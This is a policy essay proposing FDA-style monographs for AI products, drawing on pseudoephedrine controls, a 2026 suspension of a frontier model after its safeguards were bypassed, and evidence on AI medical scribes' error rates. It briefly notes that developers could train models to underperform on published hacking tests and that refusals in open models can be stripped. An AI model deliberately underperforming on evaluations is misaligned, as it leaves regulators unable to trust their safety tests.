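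Expiry dates don't prevent harm from a bad update made before they arrive, so companies would also have to retest after changes, even when a model's average performance improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that an update can raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases that used to work, and that no single warning sign predicts which ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measures this loss in models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. A note-taker that improved on average could still put patients at risk if its new errors were mostly about allergies.

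*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases, to see what has broken, and on a fresh set that differs from past cases. It also defines a simple measure of drift:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests that the two versions handle differently. A high D may mean the new version is correcting old mistakes, but the company can still use it to decide where to look. D doesn't capture changes within an answer. If a note-taker writes 50 milligrams where it used to write 5, both outputs count as answers. For clinic notes, it would be better to compare the drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses in the two drafts.

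This could make retesting fairly cheap. Suppose a company keeps 10,000 recordings, with the patients' permission, and an update changes one of those facts in 5% of the notes. Clinicians would have to check 500 notes instead of 10,000. At 20 minutes per note and $190 an hour, that would cost about $32,000 instead of more than $600,000. The 5% is a guess. Some differences will also be random, so the company should first run the old version twice on the same recordings to see how often those facts change without an update.

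Not every change needs the full test, but Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, worry that regulators will treat fine-tuning or added document search as a low-risk variation on the same model when it may alter the risks considerably. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing vague phrases such as "material change" with specific triggers. A large shift in ability or in how often the model refuses requests would require a full new evaluation, measurable drift would require updated documents, and a changed component would require an entry in a public log. A cleared use should probably go through the full test when it gets a new model, any fine-tuning or a new tool, and through at least the fixed set of cases when it gets new instructions.

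Companies could run most of this testing themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that check each update against set standards and block any that fail until somebody has reviewed them. A regulator wouldn't have to approve anything in advance, but it could inspect the results and run its own spot tests. Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement would be enough for an automated test and a sample of human checks, though probably not for a new clinical trial.

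Some bad updates will still get through, so the conditions should require a company to keep the previous version ready while its supplier still offers it. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because it had kept an older version. But a clinic that goes back to last month's version of its AI note-taker should expect some of last month's mistakes to return. In the search experiment, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the judgements that the newer model had got right.

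## What happens when a cleared product has dangerous other uses

Retesting an AI note-taker after each update shows whether it still writes good notes, but not what else somebody could do with the model inside it. A frontier model that can draft a clinic note may also be able to help with a cyberattack. The drug panels had to consider a similar problem, because under the Code of Federal Regulations a safe OTC drug must have "low potential for harm which may result from abuse under conditions of widespread availability".

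The words about availability made the test demanding, because a panel had to assess a drug as if every supermarket sold it and nobody asked buyers what they wanted it for. A drug had to stay on prescription if its toxicity or "other potential for harmful effect" made it safe only under a doctor's supervision. The regulation therefore provided for two categories, open sale and prescription, but pseudoephedrine ended up somewhere between them.

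### Pseudoephedrine goes behind the counter

Pseudoephedrine unblocks noses, and the FDA's monograph for cold medicines lets adults take up to 240 milligrams a day. It does little harm to most people who follow the label. But criminals can turn it into methamphetamine, and by the early 2000s thousands of small illegal laboratories in the United States were getting it from ordinary shops. The worst harm came from people who bought it to make methamphetamine, so studies of patients taking the tablets would not have revealed that harm.

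The FDA left pseudoephedrine in the monograph. Congress restricted its sale through a separate law, the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which was enacted in March 2006. Shops must keep the drug behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a logbook, which the shop must keep for at least two years. A shop may sell one customer no more than 3.6 grams a day, and a customer may buy no more than 9 grams from shops in 30 days. Sellers must also train their staff and certify to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that they have done so.

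People with colds can still buy plenty under these limits. Nine grams is about 366 of the common 30-milligram tablets (the law doesn't count the weight of the salt in them), which would last one person 45 days at the maximum dose.

The evidence on the law's effect is mixed. In January 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that police found about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories and related sites in 2004 but only about 7,000 in 2007. Restrictions that several states had introduced before the federal ones also contributed to the fall. By 2010 the number had risen back to about 15,000. Producers had switched to methods suited to very small batches, and groups of people were going from pharmacy to pharmacy, each buying no more than the legal limit. Some states linked the logbooks electronically, which blocked sales to individuals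 who were over the limit, but the auditors found that it hadn't reduced the number of laboratories.

In a 2014 paper, Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated that the state restrictions cut the number of laboratories by 36%, but they found little sign that people used less methamphetamine. Large producers in Mexico could supply the market, and they later switched to other raw materials. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and fewer poisoned children, so the law was probably worth having. But it also left people with colds worse off, because manufacturers filled the open shelves with phenylephrine, which doesn't seem to work.

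### A label, a model and three ways to sell it

A monograph binds the seller but doesn't control what a buyer does at home. Similarly, an AI company could advertise its system only for writing clinic notes, print every required warning, and still have customers who use it for something else.

AI companies have one advantage over drug makers because they can sell the use of a model without handing it over, whereas anyone who buys cold tablets containing pseudoephedrine gets the drug itself. How much a buyer can do with a model depends on how the company sells it.

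A locked-down product limits users to what its interface allows. A clinic, for example, uploads a recording and gets back a note with fixed headings, with no box for asking the model anything else. Someone might still get unrelated answers out of it, but the developer probably sells easier access to the same model elsewhere. With open access, through a chatbot or a direct connection for programmers, customers can ask for almost anything, though the developer can still filter requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts.

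Downloadable weights remove most of that control. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) acknowledges that people can remove the refusals from an open model, sometimes very easily, and that it may be impossible to withdraw the model once it is in circulation. The essay still argues for allowing open models by default, because outsiders can inspect them for hidden faults and specialists can adapt them. A small business can also run one without sending its data to the developer, which would matter to a clinic with recordings of its patients. It also argues that safeguards inside the model are only one defence among many, since banks can block payments and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous materials.

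Those benefits are real, but the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests on simulated networks have made one of the essay's claims hard to defend for hacking. The essay argued in August 2025, when the claim was still defensible, that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage.

For an AI monograph, the abuse test should apply to the finished system and measure what it adds to criminals' existing capabilities. If anyone can already use a model through a public chatbot, a locked-down note-taker built on it gives criminals almost nothing new. The same is true of a clinic running its own copy of a model that anyone can download. A product adds more risk if the developer has withheld the underlying model from the public because of what it can do. Every company that builds on such a model holds credentials for it, and a thief who stole them might bypass the locked-down interface.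 A panel could reasonably exclude restricted models from cleared products unless the task required one, which would rule them out for drafting clinic notes.

A panel could clear many locked-down products, each harmless by itself, without doing anything about the public chatbot. Somebody else would have to decide whether the chatbot should be on sale.

### Regulating uses, models or companies

People who want rules for frontier AI disagree about what should trigger them. A monograph is a form of use-based regulation. Supporters of use-based regulation argue that developers can experiment freely if the law covers only what people do with the results, and a regulator can measure errors in clinic notes much more easily than danger in general. The weakness is that somebody planning a cyberattack will ignore the monograph. Criminal law covers the attack, but it usually applies after the damage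 is done.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also object to the cost of use-based rules. These rules seem to spare developers, but the customers who have to comply with them may decide not to adopt AI at all. This is a fair objection to the long lists of duties in the EU's AI Act, but a weaker one to a monograph that a clinic's supplier could satisfy on the clinic's behalf.

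*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an influential case for regulating models. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that the abilities can then spread quickly to other people. It called for official safety standards and some way of enforcing them, possibly including licences, along with registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were building. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, and monitor it afterwards.

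The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would have required developers to write plans for preventing disasters such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

OpenAI released its o1 model that same month, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite it to show the threshold's flaws. The model did better partly because it used more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A small version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. The computing used in training is also hard to measure. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed runs that the developer restarted, or the computing used to generate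 training data. States might decide differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies instead. A law could apply to any firm that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research, which they expect would cover five to ten American developers. It could then address matters that go beyond any one model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They accept that other kinds of rules have a role, and they leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

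Their argument about thresholds is convincing, and the number of companies seems manageable. But a spending threshold would miss a small firm that acquired dangerous abilities cheaply, for instance by modifying a downloaded model, and it would do little about developers abroad. The best reply is that new abilities have tended to appear first at the companies that spend the most, so regulators who watched those companies would get at least some months of warning.

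American law uses all three approaches for pseudoephedrine. The monograph governs its use as a decongestant, the 2005 Act restricts its retail sale, and the DEA registers the companies that make and import it. AI could have a similar arrangement. Doctors and statisticians would write the monograph for clinic notes, while a security agency oversaw the largest developers and their models, much as the EU has separate duties for models. A medical panel isn't qualified to judge whether a model could break into a power grid, and if it tried to settle that question in the monograph, it would probably never finish.

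### The June order

The United States had no statute of this kind when the question became urgent in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak, and each company chose who could take part in its own programme.

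On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

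The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers could release a model without taking part, so the order created neither a general permit nor a specific one, as Biber and Ruhl use those terms.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners working on cyber defence.

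Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either product inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

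Anthropic reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and it concedes that probably no developer can make such safeguards completely reliable. The dispute was about how much this failure mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new frontier models. Anthropic later found in tests that weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration that had caused the most concern.

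Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so other researchers could check the claim. The comparison is also the right one, because a safeguard's failure adds little danger if people can already do the same thing with other products.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave a House committee more of the government's reasoning. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the government makes independent assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He did confirm that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because this type of letter didn't require their review. Axios' *Commerce Department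 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also complained that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, and kept the right to change the list at any time. His department had first examined what he called "diversion risks". Drug regulators also use the word "diversion", for the movement of medicines or their ingredients into illegal markets. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

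Fable came back with a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and the system passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone fixing an ordinary bug may therefore get the weaker product, much as a shopper with a cold may find only phenylephrine on the shelf, although Opus 4.8, unlike phenylephrine, works.

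### Was it legal, and was it fair?

The Commerce Department had used a rule that lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rule fits. The department cited a provision on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere. A person who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department's best argument may be that a rival could copy some of the model's abilities by collecting enormous numbers of answers. The essay finds that argument strained because, in comparable cases, the rules don't treat the mere possibility of extraction as an export.

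In a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress also questioned whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires for newly controlled technologies. A company sued over the directive five days later.

*The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to the whole procedure and calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval and thinks it unsuitable for fast-moving AI. But he points out that the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, under powers that Congress has defined, and give companies and scientists some opportunity to object. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside knew what would make a model too dangerous or safe enough.

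He overstates the lack of expert assessment. Kessler's testimony suggests there was some, and Anthropic reports that a Commerce Department testing centre examined both its old and new safeguards. The rest of the criticism is sound, because an assessment that nobody can read doesn't show the next developer what to do. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute makes the process transparent and fair. The company and one of the sharpest critics of AI licensing were therefore asking Congress for much the same thing.

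The FDA can't order a recall of most drugs, while the Commerce Department took an AI product away from users worldwide in one evening. The government sometimes has to act quickly, and an AI statute should allow for that, as drug law does with interim orders. The statute could let the government suspend a model at once but require it to publish its reasons within, say, two weeks, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

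### A framework nobody outside can read

Over the summer, it became less clear that the order's ban on compulsory licensing held in practice. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, cites two unnamed sources who described officials deciding which organisations could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. But in his announcement about Fable, Lutnick described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route.

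The White House finished the framework in August and went through it with more than a dozen companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that no single official or department had been put in charge and that the framework covers only closed models. If it does leave out open models, the government is testing models that their developers can still shut off, but not those that nobody can recall. Starting with closed models may be practical, since most of the most capable models are closed, but it would be strange not to extend the framework to open ones later.

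In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. On 30 September, the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a further voluntary agreement, a four-point plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

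The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed uncertainties as basic as which models the framework covers. It apparently remained unpublished in early December. By then Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable to the public, so the June controls had not kept the product line off the market for long.

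Some of the secrecy is defensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry it most. But publishing the deadlines, the grounds for restricting a model and the way to appeal wouldn't help an attacker. A company has to be able to read a monograph to conform to it, and a small developer can't follow a framework that officials have shown only to its larger competitors.

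### Identity checks for AI

Fable and Mythos resemble cold medicine sold on the open shelf and behind the counter. The same model underlies both, and the company decides which customers get the version with fewer restrictions. Verified access looks attractive in this comparison because people who defend computer networks need a model that will look for weaknesses, and a general ban would take it from them as well as from attackers.

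Nearly anyone can buy tablets kept behind the pharmacy counter by showing identification and signing. Mythos 5, by contrast, returned in June only to organisations on a list that officials had approved, so a small security firm with an excellent reason to use it had no published standard to meet. A fairer system would publish its requirements, such as a verified identity, a relevant job and secure computers, and admit anyone who met them.

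In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects selective access to become normal. A new model might go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to companies that pass strict identity checks, and reach everyone else months later through limited products. Start-ups and foreign countries would suffer most. He also worries that a government that controls access would use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations. He would prefer to reduce the need for restrictions by fixing vulnerable software and screening the manufacture of dangerous biological materials. That would help, but it takes years, and identity checks could start sooner.

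The limits on quantity would be harder to copy. They work for pseudoephedrine, as far as they do, because making methamphetamine in bulk takes far more tablets than anyone with a cold needs. Some misuse of AI also requires heavy use, including large hacking campaigns and copying a model by collecting its answers, so unusual volume is a reasonable warning sign. Other misuse could require only one good answer. A daily limit wouldn't prevent that, so the developer would have to rely on filters and on knowing who the customer was.

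Criminals would also get around the checks much as they did in pharmacies, by spreading their requests across several accounts and companies. Developers could share the identities of customers they had banned. Judging by the linked pharmacy logs, this would probably stop careless offenders but miss groups whose members each stayed within the rules. It would also create a sensitive database, because requests to an AI system can reveal far more about someone than a purchase of cold tablets, so companies should share as little as possible. If a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can't check the requests people make on their own copies.

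The evidence from pseudoephedrine suggests that verified access would have modest effects. It might make attacks slower and more expensive for amateurs without much affecting well-funded groups, who could find another model. Even a delay of a few months has some value if defenders use it to repair their systems, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

A monograph could use verified access by limiting sales of some cleared products to certain buyers. This would be easy for note-taking products because their customers are clinics and hospitals with licences that a seller can check. A homework tutor for the public would have to be safe enough to sell to anyone.

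The Fable episode also exposed a risk to products that had not caused the problem. A note-taker built on Fable 5 would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June. Even if Anthropic could have checked users' nationality, a doctor working in Ohio on a temporary visa would probably have lost access. A company selling a cleared product should therefore have a second model ready, preferably from another developer, that has already passed the same tests. Congress could also let locked-down products keep running while the government suspends open access to their underlying model, unless the government finds that people are getting open access through the products themselves.

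## A draft monograph for AI medical note-taking

AI note-taking is a good first candidate for class clearance. The task is narrow, many companies sell much the same product, and a doctor is supposed to read the note before it enters the patient's record. The products, usually called ambient AI scribes, record a medical visit, transcribe it and use a language model to draft the note. Researchers have also tested them in randomised trials, but mostly to find out whether they help doctors. A panel would still need to know what happens to patients when a note is wrong.

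### What the trials found

The largest of three recent trials took place at UCLA between November 2024 and January 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival product called Nabla, or write notes as usual. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The 1.7% reduction with DAX could easily have been due to chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds a note for Nabla and 5 for DAX. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, which probably reduced the measured savings.

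Both products improved the UCLA doctors' scores on a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, by 2.8 points for DAX and 2.7 for Nabla on a scale from 10 to 50. Oddly, DAX did as well as Nabla despite saving almost no time. Perhaps scribes make note-writing less tiring without making it much faster, or perhaps the doctors felt better because they expected to.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All of them got a scribe made by Abridge, but they started in three waves, six weeks apart and in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports that the burnout measure, which runs from 1 to 5, fell by 0.44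 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62) from a starting level of about 2.5. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which missed the stricter threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set because they were testing two main outcomes.

The Wisconsin practitioners also spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour workday, and that result held when the researchers removed outliers. Work outside normal hours seemed to fall by half an hour, but when they excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the drop was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

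*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Duke in which 160 clinicians tried two AI scribes in turn. Burnout scores fell with both, and one saved about three minutes a day more than the other. The trial had no comparison group without a scribe, so it can't show how much of the fall in burnout the software caused.

The clinicians in all three trials knew when they had a scribe, and those at Wisconsin and Duke had volunteered. Studies without a control group have more impressive results but provide weaker evidence. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, for example, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time savings as low certainty. The range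 of its pooled estimate includes a large saving, no effect and a moderate loss.

### How often the drafts are wrong

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the rated drafts omitted something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. The doctors judged that 5.3% had an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The doctors typically rated the drafts from memory about four hours after the visit, so they probably missed some errors.

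Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked notes against transcripts instead. They ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different families then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians who checked samples without knowing the models' verdicts agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed errors.

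Many of the errors concerned allergies, medicines or the patient's identity. Two of the products also included physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one call the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the review was. When Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes and changed only the instructions, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the instructions, 28% to 97% of those notes were counted as containing an error.

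It also matters whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If a note has 20 sentences and errors fall at random, that rate puts at least one invention in about a quarter of notes, which is higher than the earlier figure of 11.5% of notes.

Clinicians also make mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own study, which found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that blinded raters preferred the human notes in every case. The gap was widest for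 a visit with background noise, for which epocrates reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for AI. The rating scale isn't very reliable, since an earlier study found almost no agreement between raters who used it on the same notes, but this is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap.

Automated checking would make all this cheaper, and it works fairly well for what a note contains, but it often misses omissions, which several human reviews have found to be the most common kind of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study of 142 consultations, found that AI judges were close to guessing when asked to spot them. This weakens a reassuring result from Wisconsin, where notes averaged 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, because the trial team's materials list an AI judge as the tool for rating quality.

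### Which category the evidence supports

A panel would have to decide which claims companies may make, as the antacid panel did with "heartburn" and "gas". The best-supported claim is that a scribe makes note-writing less burdensome for clinicians, since two controlled trials in different health systems found improvements. "Saves time" has weaker support, because one of the two products tested at UCLA saved almost none. Based on the veterans' study, the panel would probably put "writes better notes than a clinician" in Category II, the category for claims that fail the standard.

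Safety is harder to establish. A drug must cause little harm when people follow the directions, and the directions for a scribe are to read the draft and correct it. Safety therefore depends on how many serious errors remain after the clinician signs the note, which none of these studies measured. The UCLA trial recorded one mild adverse event, but it could have missed harm from errors such as an omitted allergy, which can go unnoticed for years.

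For that reason the use belongs in Category III, for insufficient evidence, even in its best-studied setting, routine clinic visits in English. Some panel members might argue for Category I because ordinary notes contain errors too, and tired doctors make more of them. They could be right, but a study could settle the question. Researchers could record every visit, randomly assign each one to a scribe or to ordinary note-writing, and have clinicians compare the signed notes with the recordings. If 1% of ordinary notes and 2% of scribe notes contained a serious error, about 2,300 visits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 minutes a note and $190 an hour, the checking would cost about $290,000. The Wisconsin health system alone has produced more than 200,000 notes with its scribe, so finding enough visits shouldn't be difficult.

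The evidence is thinner elsewhere:

- **Other languages and interpreters.** Of the patients in the Wisconsin trial, 98.1% preferred English. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. When a patient said in Spanish that she didn't hear well and the interpreter left it out, one note recorded "no other hearing problems".
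- **Emergency departments.** Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, followed a 13-month rollout in a busy department, but they set out to measure documentation time, which reveals little about errors.
- **Psychiatry.** Part of the record is the clinician's impression of the patient's mood. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe described a patient as "euphoric" who was not.
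- **Europe.** Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, have a very large sample, but it consists of editing records and a survey of clinicians, and some of the researchers have ties to the vendor.

Filing a note that nobody has read belongs in Category II in every setting, because the case for safety depends on a clinician correcting the draft.

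### The draft conditions

This provisional draft assumes that Congress has let companies continue a Category III use for a limited time while they gather evidence. It covers only the best-studied setting. A dagger (†) marks a number chosen only for illustration, which no study or agency has proposed.

| Condition | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Use and setting | Drafting the note of a routine, in-person outpatient visit with an adult, in English and without an interpreter, for the clinician who conducted it |
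| Permitted inputs | The sound of the visit, plus the patient's name, the date, and the medicine and allergy lists from the patient's record |
| Permitted outputs | A draft under fixed headings, containing only what somebody said in the visit or what the record supplied. No examination findings unless the clinician stated them. No new diagnoses, advice or orders |
| Clinician sign-off | The clinician reads and signs every note, and separately confirms the medicines, doses and allergies. The software cannot file an unsigned note |
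| Patient notice | The clinic tells the patient before recording starts. A patient who refuses still gets the appointment |
| Named test | The "Signed Note Test": an independent laboratory runs the product on 2,000† secret recordings of staged visits. Practising clinicians watch each visit and correct the draft at normal working speed. Other clinicians then compare drafts and signed notes with the recordings, using a published definition of a serious error |
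| Maximum error rates | Serious errors in no more than 4† of the 2,000 signed notes, with no more than 2† of those involving a medicine, dose or allergy. Serious errors in no more than 40† of the unsigned drafts |
| Version registration | A public entry for each version, naming the model, speech recogniser and date of testing. Every note records the version that drafted it. Clinics get 14 days'† notice of a change, except for urgent repairs |
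| Incident reports | A report to the regulator within 15 business days of learning that an error in a signed note contributed to serious harm |
| Expiry | Two years† after the conditions take effect, unless the regulator has accepted new evidence on signed notes |

The limit on signed notes is meant to show that the true rate of serious errors is below one in 200. A product exactly at that rate would have about a 3% chance of passing, while one with a rate of one in 1,000 would meet the overall limit about 95% of the time. The final checking would cost about $127,000 on the same assumptions as before, plus pay for the clinicians who correct the drafts.

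Today's products might well fail. At UC Davis, 5.3% of drafts had serious errors, so clinicians would have to catch about nine in ten of those errors to get the rate in finished notes below one in 200. They left 14.9% of drafts unedited. If those drafts had serious errors as often as the rest, they alone would put serious errors in about 0.8% of all notes. The real figure is probably lower, because doctors presumably leave the best drafts alone. The separate limit on drafts is meant to keep a company from passing just because the clinicians in the test were unusually alert.

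The test is weakened by the fact that someone who has watched a visit knows the patient less well than the doctor who conducted it, but is probably less hurried. The laboratory could reduce the difference in time pressure by mixing the task with other work. It could also plant known errors in some drafts to measure how many the clinicians catch, much as airports project fake weapons onto X-ray screens to keep their staff attentive.

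The monograph has to define a serious error because, as Fox and colleagues showed, a change in instructions can alter the number of serious errors counted far more than most differences between products do. Published frameworks don't yet provide the pass marks. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, a coalition of health organisations, suggests ways to measure whether a scribe improves the visit itself, but sets no external pass mark for that.

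Including the medicine list and the patient's name in the inputs should prevent some invented details. None of the scribes in the study of 142 consultations had access to a patient record. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, which a record would have supplied, the share of notes with an error fell from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Notifying patients should be little burden for clinics, since only 22 patients, less than 0.1%, declined in the Wisconsin trial. Version registration would change current practice more. Afshar and Baumann report that hospitals don't control updates or get notice of them, and Fox and colleagues couldn't obtain a version number from any of their three vendors.

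### Ontario's approved list

Ontario has tried something similar by approving a list of 20 scribe vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose them. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's (2026) summary of the findings, health officials' tests found at least one problem with every vendor. More than half of the vendors' products produced incorrect medical information, such as the wrong medicine, 45% invented content and 30% left things out. These are shares of vendors, not of notes, and cover products in use up to the summer of 2025.

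Ontario scored vendors on a points system in which the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the total and a presence in the province for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A company could therefore make up for poor notes by having a local office. The draft monograph avoids this by making each error limit a separate requirement.

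CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario also didn't require users to confirm that they had checked a note, and that the auditor recommended building a confirmation step into the software. A minister replied that doctors still make the final decisions. Doctors do decide what to prescribe, but a doctor prescribing next year may rely on a note that a colleague signed without reading. A confirmation button won't make anyone read carefully, so the draft also includes tests of signed notes.

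### What clearance would add

Software that only drafts notes probably falls outside the FDA's device rules, but the agency's latest guidance doesn't confirm this. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that neither of the two guidance documents the FDA revised in January 2026 specifically mentions AI, even though its commissioner presented them as a way to promote AI innovation. The law firm Frier Levitt adds that the guidance on decision support doesn't directly address documentation assistants. Companies are therefore relying mostly on their own reading of the statute. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, write that the technology "has largely sidestepped regulatory requirements" and that doctors adopted it well before there was solid evidence that it is safe.

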